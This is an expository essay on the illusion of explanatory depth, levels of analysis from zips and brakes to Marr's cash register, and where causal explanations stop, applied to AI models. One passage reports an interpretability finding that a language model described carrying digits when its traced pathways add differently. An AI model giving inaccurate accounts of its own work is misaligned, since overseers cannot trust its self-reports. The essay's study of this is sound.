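# Levels of analysis and the stopping point of causal explanations: why shallow understanding feels deep, and whether explanations of AI models add to it

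## The illusion of explanatory depth and two of its proposed causes

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to rate their understanding of how something works higher before they try to explain it than after. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the effect in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) lists later findings of it in children and adults, in experts and novices, and for subjects ranging from household devices to the consequences of government policies.

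Most adults have used a zip thousands of times and would say that they know how it works. If asked to explain it, they would probably begin with the slider, which joins the teeth on the way up and separates them on the way down. That is true, but it only describes what anyone can see. It does not explain why the teeth hold when someone tugs at the two sides of a jacket, even though the slider can part them with almost no force. A proper explanation has to mention that each tooth has a bump on one face and a hollow on the other, that the teeth of the two rows alternate, and that a bump can slip into or out of the neighbouring hollow only where the rows bend, inside the slider. Many people do not realise they never knew this until they try to explain it. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes the same point with the flush toilet, which a person may be surprised to find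 hard to explain.

### Function, mechanism, level and end state

A thing's function is what it does or is for, seen from outside. Its mechanism is its parts, what each one does, and how together they produce its behaviour. A zip's function is to open and close a garment, and its mechanism is the teeth, the slider and the way they engage. A person can know a thing's function well and its mechanism badly. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) distinguish knowing how to operate a device from knowing how its parts interact, and note that everyday English uses the same words for both. Someone who cannot pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

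People use the word "level" in two ways. A level of composition is a place in the ordering of wholes and parts. For example, a car contains a brake, the brake contains a brake pad, and the pad consists of molecules. A level of description is one of several ways to describe the same system. One can describe a pocket calculator by the task it performs (addition), the procedure it follows (carrying digits from column to column), or the circuits that run the procedure. Each of these describes the whole calculator. Rozenblit and Keil's example, a car, concerns levels of composition.

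The end state of an explanation is the point at which it counts as complete. "What is the capital of Peru?" has a definite end state, since one name finishes the answer. "How does a zip work?" has an indeterminate one, because the question doesn't settle how far the answer should go. One person may reasonably stop at the bumps and hollows on the teeth, while another goes on to ask why brass is stiff enough to hold.

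### The experiment

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (expert understanding). The training included examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, so participants had some idea of what a high score required. They then rated how well they felt they understood each of 48 items, including a zip and a can opener.

Each participant then wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of four of the items, including how each step causes the next, and gave a second rating. Next, the experimenters asked a diagnostic question, which a person can answer correctly only by knowing the mechanism, and participants gave a third rating. They then read a short explanation by an expert and gave a fourth. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, followed the same procedure with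 a zip and a manual air pump. One of their diagnostic questions was how pulling the pump's handle brings air into the chamber. Their version also included a fifth rating, of how well people understood the item after reading the expert's explanation.

In the philosopher Petri Ylikoski's retelling of the procedure (2009, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*), the second, third and fourth ratings all concern what the participant knew at the outset. A person who goes from 5 to 3 has therefore withdrawn an earlier judgement, not forgotten anything. The standard also becomes stricter during the session. At the second rating people have only their own attempt to judge by, while at the fourth they have, for the first time, an explanation that someone competent regarded as finished.

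Ylikoski reports that, across several studies, ratings fell sharply each time participants rated their understanding again, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor give the size of the fall as a Cohen's d of 0.49, which other researchers had calculated from the means and standard deviations of the second and third studies in the original paper. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, so the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation. This is a moderate effect. The ratings from before and after overlap a good deal, and an experimenter comparing two separate groups would need 64 people in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

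Ratings fell more for explanations than for facts, procedures and stories, which suggests that general overconfidence is not the whole cause. Education does not simply remove the illusion. In a study by Fisher and Keil that Gaviria and Corredor describe, graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from the field they had trained in, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Much of the later evidence comes from students, including 83 undergraduates in Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's experiment and 262 college students in Gaviria and Corredor's.

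Silk-Eglit and Kurtz doubt that the whole fall in ratings reflects an illusion. The instruction to rate "how well you feel you understand each one" doesn't specify what kind of understanding to rate. People might reasonably rate their grasp of a zip's function at first, and consider its mechanism only after the experimenter has made them write about it. Part of the fall would then come from a change in what they are rating. Zemla and Corral reply that the training already included a detailed account of a mechanism, so anyone who still rates function after seeing it is mistaken about their own knowledge. That seems right if people keep the training example in mind through a list of 48 items, which is a fair amount to expect.

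### What a rating of one's own understanding measures

Understanding is different from the sense of understanding, which is the feeling of having understood. Ylikoski, following Wittgenstein, takes understanding to be an ability that rests on knowledge of what depends on what. A person can show it by intervening successfully (repairing the thing, say), by predicting what the thing will do, or by explaining it. The wider the range of faults a person can repair or questions they can answer, the deeper their understanding. The sense of understanding is only a fallible sign of this ability, since people can feel they understand something when they don't, and some understand a thing without having any particular feeling about it.

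Rozenblit and Keil's scale records how well people feel they understand something. The written explanation tests only one of the abilities involved in understanding, the ability to explain. A cyclist who writes a poor account of the gears may still be able to replace a slipped chain. A low second rating is therefore compatible with a good deal of practical understanding, but it does show that the first rating was a bad guide to whether the person could explain.

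The sense of understanding may be useful even though it is unreliable. Ylikoski takes from Keil the idea that it works as a stopping device, marking the point at which a person knows enough to get on with things and can stop searching. Completely understanding even a simple object would take more time than it is worth, if it is possible at all. A rough, early signal is good enough for using a zip, but it becomes a handicap when a person has to explain the zip to someone else or repair it.

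### Four proposed causes

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four things that might contribute to the illusion, and Ylikoski closely paraphrases their list. The first is that people mistake relations they can see in the object in front of them for relations they hold in their heads. The last is that people rarely give explanations, so they have few past successes and failures to judge by.

The second proposed cause is "a confusion of higher and lower levels of analysis", or level confusion. Someone explaining how a car works might describe in general terms what the brakes do, then what the brake lines and brake pads do, and could go on to break these down in the same way. A person who gains insight into a function near the top may, "with that rush of insight", falsely assume that they also understand further levels down. A driver who has just learned that a brake works by pressing a pad against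 a turning disc has learned something true and useful, but may mistakenly feel equally well informed about why the fluid in the line carries the pressure of the pedal to the wheel, or what makes the pad grip.

The third is that the end state of an explanation is often "largely indeterminate from the posing of the question", so someone who starts on one can rarely tell what it would contain when finished. This makes it hard to test oneself. Someone trying to recall the capital of Peru knows at once whether a name has come to mind, but someone silently explaining how a zip works has nothing to check the explanation against and will probably stop when they feel they understand it.

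Both causes depend on the possibility of always carrying a causal explanation further, but either could operate without the other. A mechanic may know that the chemistry of the brake pad belongs to a separate level and still be unable to say whether an explanation of the brake that omits it is complete. Conversely, an examiner could specify exactly what an answer must contain, and a candidate who has just heard a lecture on the general principle might still feel sure of the details. Naming the level that the question is about would address level confusion, while saying in advance what a full answer includes would address the indeterminate end state. Ylikoski thought that more explicit habits of explanation might help with the end state and with the lack of practice, but he was not very hopeful, since research on reading had shown how hard it is to get people to judge their own comprehension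 accurately.

### What the original paper tested

Rozenblit and Keil tested the existence of the illusion much more thoroughly than its causes. They showed that ratings fall, and that they fall further for explanations than for other kinds of knowledge. Their one test of level confusion was indirect. It compared devices with natural phenomena such as tides, which have no function to mistake for a mechanism. The illusion appeared for both and was somewhat larger for devices. Zemla and Corral describe this difference as marginally significant, and it led Rozenblit and Keil to call confusion of function and mechanism "a small factor in overconfidence for devices". The test also covers only part of the proposal, because an explanation of tides still has levels, and a person could overestimate their grasp of the lower ones.

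Some evidence also supported the first cause. People initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts, as one would expect if they mistook what they can see for what they know. But Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts in total, so they may be easier to understand. The indeterminate end state and the lack of practice were plausible conjectures, but no experiment in the paper varied either of them on its own.

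Gaviria and Corredor wrote in 2024 that researchers had reached no consensus on the causes. In earlier experiments, they had found a larger illusion for topics that people think one ought to be able to explain, but in their 2024 experiment, on events in national history, this social pressure had no direct effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds another possible cause, the belief that one already "knows" whatever one could easily find with a search engine or by asking an AI.

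### From zips to AI models

Ylikoski argued that scientists are in a worse position than the participants in these experiments, because nobody can give them the correct expert explanation afterwards. The end state of their explanations is therefore even less determinate. The same holds for anyone who wants to understand a large AI model, a program that engineers train on data instead of writing its rules by hand. The engineers know what arithmetic the model performs but cannot fully explain how it produces the model's behaviour. People who describe such models still have to stop somewhere, and they commonly use three kinds of description. A feature attribution scores how much each input, such as a word or a patch of an image, contributed to one output. A concept label attaches a human word, such as "dog" or "anger", to a pattern of activity inside the model. Taking the intentional stance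 means treating the model as a rational agent and using its beliefs and goals to predict and explain what it does.

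## How explanations nest from function to parts to physics

An explanation can move down through levels of composition or levels of description, and many mix the two. Separating the two kinds of level makes it easier to see what someone who understands one level has and has not learned.

### Wholes and parts

The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), suggests asking three questions about any set of levels: what is being ranked, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items at the same level? He focuses on mechanisms that contain other mechanisms. The items ranked there are activities, and one activity is at a lower level than another if it is a component of the other. A component must contribute to what the whole does, not just lie inside it. Craver's example is Eric, who plays on a champion pool team. The contraction of Eric's arm muscles contributes to his shot, and the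 shot contributes to the team's victory. Eric's hair is also part of him, but it doesn't help explain the victory.

Craver's main example is a rat learning its way through a maze. Part of that activity takes place in the hippocampus, a brain region that forms a kind of map of the maze. The map depends on changes in the strength of the connections between hippocampal cells, and those changes depend on a type of receptor in the connections. Each step explains an activity that the previous step left unexplained, and one could go on into the chemistry of the receptor.

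Levels of this kind are local. It makes sense to ask whether the receptor is at a lower level than the hippocampus, but not whether the hippocampus is at a lower level than some part of the kidney, since neither contributes to the other. Craver contrasts this with Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's 1958 proposal that the whole world has six layers, from elementary particles up to societies. Craver, Tabery and Illari later warned in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science* (2024) of a "considerable danger of equivocation", because claims about levels of mechanisms do not carry over to levels of size or to the ranking of scientific disciplines.

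Some philosophers would go further and drop the word "level". *Levels of Organization*, a paper by Markus Eronen, argues that even Craver's account has fundamental problems, and that the concepts of scale and composition can explain more clearly what levels are meant to explain. The examples below rely only on composition, which both sides accept.

### One system under several descriptions

Levels of description work differently. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) explained them with a supermarket cash register, and he distinguished three.

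The top level concerns what the cash register does, which is add, and why. To explain why it adds rather than multiplies, Marr listed what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Addition is the operation that meets these conditions. Marr called this the computational level, a slightly misleading name because the level describes the problem and leaves out the steps of the computation.

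The steps belong to the middle level, which Marr called representation and algorithm. A designer must choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure that works on numbers written that way. Most registers use decimal digits, add from the right and carry. The choice of notation matters a good deal, since multiplying is much harder in Roman numerals than in decimal.

The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which played noughts and crosses without losing.

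All three descriptions are of the whole machine, as with the pocket calculator. Craver points out that an algorithm is not located inside a computation in the way that a receptor is located inside the connection between two cells, so going from task to procedure doesn't reveal anything smaller. One can still combine the two orderings, because a description of the hardware will usually list parts, and those parts have parts of their own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also describes a whole system.

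Marr thought that different facts need to be explained at different levels. The afterimage left by looking at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical workings of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A brain network with two stable states presumably plays a part in the flipping, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing fits two different cubes.

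### A car brake, step by step

Someone who knows only what the brake pedal is for can stop the car and predict that a harder push will stop it sooner. If the pedal goes soft and sinks towards the floor, they will know that something is wrong but not what, because they can't work out from the pedal's function how a push reaches the wheels.

In most cars, the push on the brake pedal travels through fluid. The pedal drives a piston into a cylinder of brake fluid, which hardly compresses, so the pressure rises all along the lines to the wheels. Pressure is force divided by area, so a wide piston at the wheel pushes harder than the narrow one near the pedal. If a force of 1,500 newtons acts on a piston of 3 square centimetres, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre, and a piston of 20 square centimetres at the wheel pushes with 10,000 newtons. Someone who knows this can work out that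 a soft pedal probably means air has got into the line, because air compresses and part of the pedal's travel goes into squeezing bubbles. They can fix it by bleeding the air out, but they may still not know what the piston at the wheel pushes against.

A disc brake presses two pads against opposite faces of a metal disc that turns with the wheel. A mechanic who knows this can trace a grinding noise to a pad that has worn down to its metal backing, and replace it. But the arrangement of pads and disc does not explain why a car with good pads and full brake pressure may barely slow down at the bottom of a mountain road.

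That requires some knowledge of friction. The friction force is roughly the force pressing two surfaces together multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which depends on the materials. With a coefficient of 0.4, two pads that each press with 10,000 newtons drag on the disc with 8,000 newtons in total. The brake also has to turn the car's motion into heat. A car of 1,500 kilograms travelling at 30 metres per second has 675,000 joules of kinetic energy, about enough to bring two litres of tap water to the boil. Very hot pads can lose much of their grip, and if the coefficient halves, so does the drag. A driver who knows this can predict the trouble on a long descent and choose a low gear at the top. But this description relies on a measured coefficient and doesn't explain why it is 0.4 or why heat reduces it.

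Surfaces that look flat touch only at small raised patches. There the molecules of the pad and the disc attract one another, and the disc can slide only by breaking these contacts or tearing material away. When a pad overheats, the resin binding it begins to decompose and releases gas between the surfaces. A chemist who understands this can design a pad that grips at higher temperatures. Explaining why molecules attract at all in turn requires electric charge and quantum mechanics. But someone who knew only about the molecules could not tell whether there is air in the brake line, or even which pedal applies the brakes.

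Of these steps, only those from car to brake, from brake to pad and from pad to molecule lead from a whole to a part. The step from the fluid line to the pad leads from cause to effect. Both are parts of the brake, and on Craver's definition neither is at a lower level than the other. Friction isn't a part of the pad either, because it describes what the pad and the disc do together. A person who learns about brake fluid and then about pads may feel that they have gone one level deeper each time, even though the second step stayed on the same level.

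### Why knowing one level does not give the next

Many different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisation. A bicycle brake may use a cable, and a heavy lorry uses compressed air. An electric car can slow down by running its motor as a generator, and the driver may not be able to tell whether the brake pads have touched the discs. Knowing the function rules out some mechanisms, because a brake has to take energy out of the vehicle's motion, but it leaves many possible.

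Marr had met the problem in his own research. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for combining the images from two eyes into a perception of depth. Experiments on human vision then convinced them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed a different one. Their theory of the task was right and did not change, but it had not prevented them from being wrong about how the brain performs it.

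Working upwards from the parts is no easier, because one part can serve several functions. The brake pedal also switches on the brake lights and turns off the cruise control. The fluid and pistons that stop the car also serve its stability control, which can brake a single wheel to correct a skid. Someone who removed and measured the pistons would not discover this. As Craver says, what counts as a component depends on which activity of the whole we are trying to explain.

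The surroundings matter too. Brakes stop the wheels, but the car stops because its tyres grip the road. An engineer who fully understood the brake but didn't know the road was icy would underestimate the stopping distance.

### Why the lower level does not make the higher one redundant

A reductionist could reply that the engineer didn't know enough, and that talk of brakes would add nothing for someone who knew the laws of physics and where every particle of the car and the road was.

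Putnam, who had moved away from the six-layer picture by then, gave a well-known answer in 1975. His example is a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch high. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch high goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, one could treat the peg and the board as two clouds of particles and calculate that no possible path takes the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought this was either no explanation or a very poor one. A better explanation is that both objects are rigid and the peg's square face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for a one-inch circle. This explanation also holds for pegs of steel, oak or ice, while the calculation holds for only one arrangement of particles.

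Jerry Fodor had made a similar argument about whole sciences in 1974. A law of economics may apply to coins, banknotes and cheques, but these share no physical property that would let a physicist state the same law in terms of physics.

Elliott Sober defended the reductionist side in 1999. He granted that the explanation by geometry covers more cases, but argued that the explanation by particles goes deeper into each one, and that which is better depends on what a person wants to know. The particle explanation also accounts for the peg's rigidity, which the geometric one assumes. This helps when the higher-level explanation fails. A hard enough blow will drive a soft wooden peg through the round hole, and only someone who knows about wood can predict how hard. The simple rule for friction also fails in an overheated brake, and the chemist can explain why.

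Jaegwon Kim raised a more difficult objection, called causal exclusion. If the particles are enough to keep the peg out of the hole, its shape seems to have no causal role. The objection is strongest when applied to two descriptions of one thing, and much weaker when applied to a whole and its parts. Kim himself accepted, in a passage that Craver quotes, that a table with a mass of ten kilograms has powers that none of its parts has. *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation* rejects the idea that some levels, such as the lower ones, are more fundamental than others.

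We can see what each level is good for without settling the metaphysics. Even someone who believes that the particles fix everything would have to find the few facts about them that matter to whether the peg goes through, and the geometry picks out those facts.

### A language model adding 36 and 59

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts these weights to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in large amounts of text. If asked for 36 plus 59, such a model will usually answer 95, which raises the question of what procedure it uses to get that answer.

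*Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* describes a method for studying how a model reaches an answer. Researchers build a "replacement model", in which components that are easier to interpret approximate parts of the original. They then trace how features, which are patterns of activity they can attach a meaning to, influence one another on the way to an answer. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published results from applying this method to one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

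Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One approximates the sum, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model appears to have memorised this fact, much as people memorise the addition table. Together, the pathways give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

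The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also shows how one part can have several uses. The researchers found it active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number, 36, to 1959 gives the year of publication. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the answer rather than just accompanying it. The evidence for the pathways as a whole is weaker, because the researchers traced them in an approximation of the model.

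The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. They found no sign of this method in the pathways. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote in the training text, but learned to add through the adjustment of its weights, and nothing forced its explanations to match how it adds.

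The weights are one level below the pathways. Anyone who has them can write out every multiplication and addition that leads from the question to the answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation". Every neural network has one, and it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it is rarely concise or illuminating. Like Putnam's calculation with particles, it is limited to one case, so 46 plus 59 would need a separate explanation. The chip is one level below the weights, and its transistors carry out the arithmetic by switching on and off. An engineer who understands the chip can predict how much power the model will use, but can't explain why it answers 95 instead of 85.

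| Description | What is true of the model on this sum | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | It adds 36 and 59 correctly | By what procedure |
| Procedure | One pathway estimates the size of the sum while another finds its last digit | How the weights produce the pathways |
| Weights | A long series of multiplications and additions makes "95" the preferred token | Why these operations amount to adding |
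| Chip | Transistors carry out the multiplications and additions | Which program is running, and what it is for |

"It carried the 1" describes a procedure, and the evidence suggests that this model doesn't follow it. The description would be true of the child with the pencil and of most cash registers. The reply is easy to believe because its arithmetic is correct, but that shows only that the school method gives 95. A reader who takes this evidence about the task as an account of the model's procedure confuses two levels of analysis.

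Other researchers, at MIT, found that language models represent the numbers they add along a helix, a corkscrew shape, according to IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics. This might be a different mechanism for the same task. It might also be a closer look at a similar mechanism, because on a helix that turned once every ten numbers, the position around the turn would give the last digit and the height would give the rough size.

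### Do Marr's levels fit neural networks?

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that levels of analysis apply to these models, and that each level comes with methods cognitive scientists have already tested on people. At the top level, they start from the training objective, which is known because engineers write it. A system that has learned to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this ought to make no difference. They describe an experiment that supports this, in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. Describing the task simply as counting would not predict this difference, which presumably arises because people write "30" more often.

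Behaviour can also provide evidence about procedure. Models that process images sometimes report a red circle when the picture shows a red square and a blue circle. People make the same mistake when they have to take in several objects at once, and Ku and colleagues infer that models and people both handle the objects in parallel, using features such as colour and shape that different objects share. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) similarly holds that experiments with the wording of a request and research on a model's internal workings meet at the level of the algorithm. The addition example suggests a limit. Patterns of error over many sums could reveal something about how a model adds, but the model described the wrong procedure when asked directly.

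The levels have also helped to explain why several groups of researchers came to different conclusions about how small networks trained on modular addition (addition as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) do the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that the networks' circuits differ but carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The paper divides the levels differently from Marr, though. It places this shared algorithm at the computational level, where he put only the task and the reasons for it.

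Researchers differ most clearly on what counts as the lowest level. Ku and colleagues treat a language model's units and weights as its implementation. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) identify the substrate as the computer hardware, which engineers understand very well. They add that the code and the training objective are also known, yet people still fail to predict what the models can do. On their view, we lack an understanding of the procedures in between, which training has built into the weights. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) place a neural network's processes at the algorithmic level. They are writing about the human mind, so the network serves as a model of the procedure and the brain is the hardware. Thomas Griffiths is an author of both this paper and the one with Ku, so the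 difference probably reflects the question being asked rather than a disagreement. Still, a claim to have explained a network "at the implementation level" could refer to at least two things, its units and weights or the hardware it runs on.

Ku and colleagues concede that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in neural networks. A cash register's procedure exists on paper before anyone builds the machine, but a trained network comes with only its weights, so researchers have to work out the procedure from them and may find more than one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of mechanisms within mechanisms to neural networks and doubt that there is a single correct way to divide one into parts. Researchers find more or fewer features in the same model depending on the settings they choose.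 Williams and colleagues would choose the division that best supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. That seems reasonable, but some divisions are still better than others, and researchers still have to test whether a given procedure matches the weights.

Other critics point out that matching human behaviour does not show that a language model works as people do, which is the problem of multiple realisation again. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) answers several of these critics in a debate about what language models can teach linguists. It cites findings that details of the models' architecture are closer than expected to existing theories of human working memory. Such findings are the right kind of evidence because they concern the procedure itself.

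*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) finds a related problem in the study of reading. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context. Researchers often calculate it with a language model and treat the result as a theory of the task that assumes nothing about the procedure. The paper argues that researchers who pick the model whose surprisal values best fit human readers have already picked a particular algorithm, and should know something about what it does.

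*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing whether AI systems are conscious, proposes dividing Marr's lowest level into three, because that level combines a system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism and the organism's interactions with its environment. Marr himself had once listed four levels, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), with one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms and another for realising those mechanisms in hardware. That older list may fit a language model better, because it puts the weights and the chip at separate levels.

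## Where a causal explanation stops

An explanation of a car brake can go down from the pads to their molecules, or back from the pressed pedal to whatever made the driver press it. Philosophers have given four main answers to when such an explanation is complete. Accident investigators and lawyers have to stop somewhere regardless, and they have their own rules for where.

### Back to earlier causes and down to the parts

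*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, which Keil wrote with the psychologist Richard Shiffrin and the statistician Stephen Stigler in 2026, has an example of each direction. In one, a drunk driver runs into the back of another car. The driver failed to brake in time because of the alcohol, and had drunk for the first time ever because their mother had died. One could go on to ask why she died.

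The other car has a history too. Its brake lights did not work, and its driver had collected insurance money after four similar accidents. Anyone who learns this may suspect a staged crash and look for causes elsewhere. The causes of an event therefore form a branching tree, and which branch people follow depends partly on what they know.

In the essay's other example, someone pushes a door open because they want something in the room. Networks of neurons produced the movement, and chemical reactions at the synapses (the connections between neurons) made the neurons fire. The essay also mentions the coordination of body, hand and eye, the physics that lets a hand push a door instead of going through it, and the person's past. Most of these explanations move to lower levels, but they don't form a single sequence, because the forces between hand and door are not part of the brain and the person's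 past leads back in time.

Two explanations can also differ without either going further than the other. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, describes a crash that would not have happened on a dry road, or with a calmer driver. The wet road did not cause the driver's anger and is not part of it. Someone who mentions only the road leaves out the anger, and would not find it by tracing what made the road wet or by describing the road in finer detail.

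### Including everything

One answer is that an explanation is complete only when it leaves nothing out. In 1981 the philosopher Peter Railton described an "ideal explanatory text", which would contain every cause of an event, the mechanism behind every causal link and the derivation of every law involved. David Lewis argued in 1986 that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example was a car crash whose causes included an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Neither philosopher expected anyone to write out the full account, and on their view a short answer counts as an explanation because it supplies part of it.

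In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, the psychologist Heck (2026) sets an equally high standard for complete understanding, which only a being that knew every variable and condition in a causal system would meet. He starts from J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In the collision, drink was not sufficient, because the crash also required another car close in front and a certain speed. It was a necessary part of that combination, because without it the driver would have stopped. The combination was sufficient for the crash but not necessary, since a sober driver looking at a phone could have hit the same car. Saying that drink caused the crash therefore leaves out the rest of the combination, and every item in it has causes of its own.

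By this standard, one explanation is clearly more complete than another if it contains everything in the other and more. But we can't use it to rank an explanation that goes back to the bereavement against one that goes down to the effect of alcohol on nerve cells. It also doesn't give a stopping point that anybody could reach. Railton and Lewis could fairly reply that they were defining explanatory information, not advising people when they had enough of it. We would still need another way to tell a good short explanation from a bad one.

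### Stopping at what a field takes as basic

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed a more modest standard in 2000. They observed that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in parts and activities that a field accepts as basic for its purposes. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and leave it to others to explain what holds a molecule together. A mechanism also has starting and finishing conditions, so its description covers a limited period. An account of how one nerve cell signals to another may begin when an electrical impulse reaches the end of the first cell, and leave out what the animal saw that set the impulse off.

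This seems right as a description of how scientists work. It also explains how they can finish anything, because each field can rely on another to take over where it stops. But where a field stops is not necessarily where it should stop. For more than two centuries, astronomers explained the orbits of planets by a force of gravity they could not explain, until Einstein went further. Their explanations of the orbits were very good, but a student who concluded that gravity needed no explanation would have been mistaken.

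Where an explanation stops also depends on the field. A road engineer may take drivers' reaction times as given, while a pharmacologist who studies alcohol starts by asking what lengthens them. Someone explaining a zip at home isn't working in a relevant field, so they have no agreed place to stop.

### Answering the question asked

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that we can't judge the answer until we know exactly what the question is. A why-question specifies the fact to explain, the alternatives to it, and the kind of relevance an answer must have. For example, "Why did the car hit the one in front?" may mean "rather than stop in time" or "rather than hit the one in the next lane". The driver's being drunk may answer the first question, but probably not the second.

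Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to find a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it didn't. His example is paresis, a brain disease that affects a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis. If Jones has paresis and Smith does not, the difference can be explained by the fact that only Jones had syphilis. But that same fact about Jones doesn't explain why he has paresis and Doe does not, if Doe also had untreated syphilis.

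A contrast therefore lets us leave out a lot, including whatever the two cases share. It does less to limit the kind of answer we can give. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had not restricted what could count as relevant. Under his account, someone who accepts astrological influence could explain the date of John F. Kennedy's death by the positions of the stars. We need an independent account of causes to rule this out.

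A contrast also doesn't stop the regress, either to finer mechanisms or to earlier causes. If we ask why the driver hit the car rather than stopping in time, the drink, the alcohol's effect on the driver's nerve cells and the earlier bereavement are all good answers, because each made the difference.

The best place to stop may depend on what the person wants to do with the answer. In *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?*, Myers and Chater (2026) accept that one can ask "why" about any explanation, but see no great problem in this because in practice people stop when an answer is good enough for their immediate goal. They measure understanding by how well someone copes with cross-questioning and new cases. The difficulty of this test depends on how persistent the questioner is, and it is very easy to pass if nobody asks anything.

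### Keeping only what made a difference

A complete explanation might instead be one that contains everything that made a difference to the outcome and nothing else. In his 1992 version of this idea, Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning just specific enough to bring it about.

Yablo's example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and at nothing else. It pecks at a scarlet card. The card is scarlet, red and coloured, so to decide which of these properties explains the peck, Yablo asks what would have happened if the card had had one without another.

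The pigeon would also have pecked at a card in another shade of red, such as crimson, so "scarlet" is too specific. It would not have pecked at a card of another colour, such as green, so "coloured" is too general. "Red" is the right description because it includes what the pecking depended on and nothing else.

The same reasoning favours a less precise description in many ordinary cases. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls off a wall, where any weight above 20 pounds would have brought it down. The proportional cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. From this description, but not from the exact weight alone, the owner can also learn how to avoid another fall.

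In 2008, Michael Strevens described a procedure for removing irrelevant detail from an explanation. We begin with a description of causes that together guarantee the event. We delete whatever we can without losing the guarantee, then make the rest as abstract as we can while still keeping it. For the collision, we delete the colour of the car and replace its exact speed with "too fast to stop in the distance available". For Putnam's peg and board, the procedure would leave the geometrical explanation.

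#### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that the pigeon example works only because we have tacitly chosen what to compare. She is criticizing James Woodward's account, in which one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second in at least some circumstances. Causes and effects in this account are variables, which can be anything with at least two possible values. Woodward's version of proportionality requires a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect.

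A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails this test, because "not scarlet" includes crimson, which makes the pigeon peck, and green, which doesn't. But the definition also allows a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable matches its behavior perfectly, and the test doesn't show that "red" is better.

| If the pigeon pecks, the cause is | The alternative is | Does each value match one outcome? | What the comparison covers |
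|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Not scarlet | No, since the pigeon also pecks at crimson | Every colour |
| Scarlet | Cyan | Yes | Two colours |
| Red | Not red | Yes | Every colour |
| Red, or food, or a tickle, or electrical stimulation of the brain | None of these | Yes | All these ways of making it peck |

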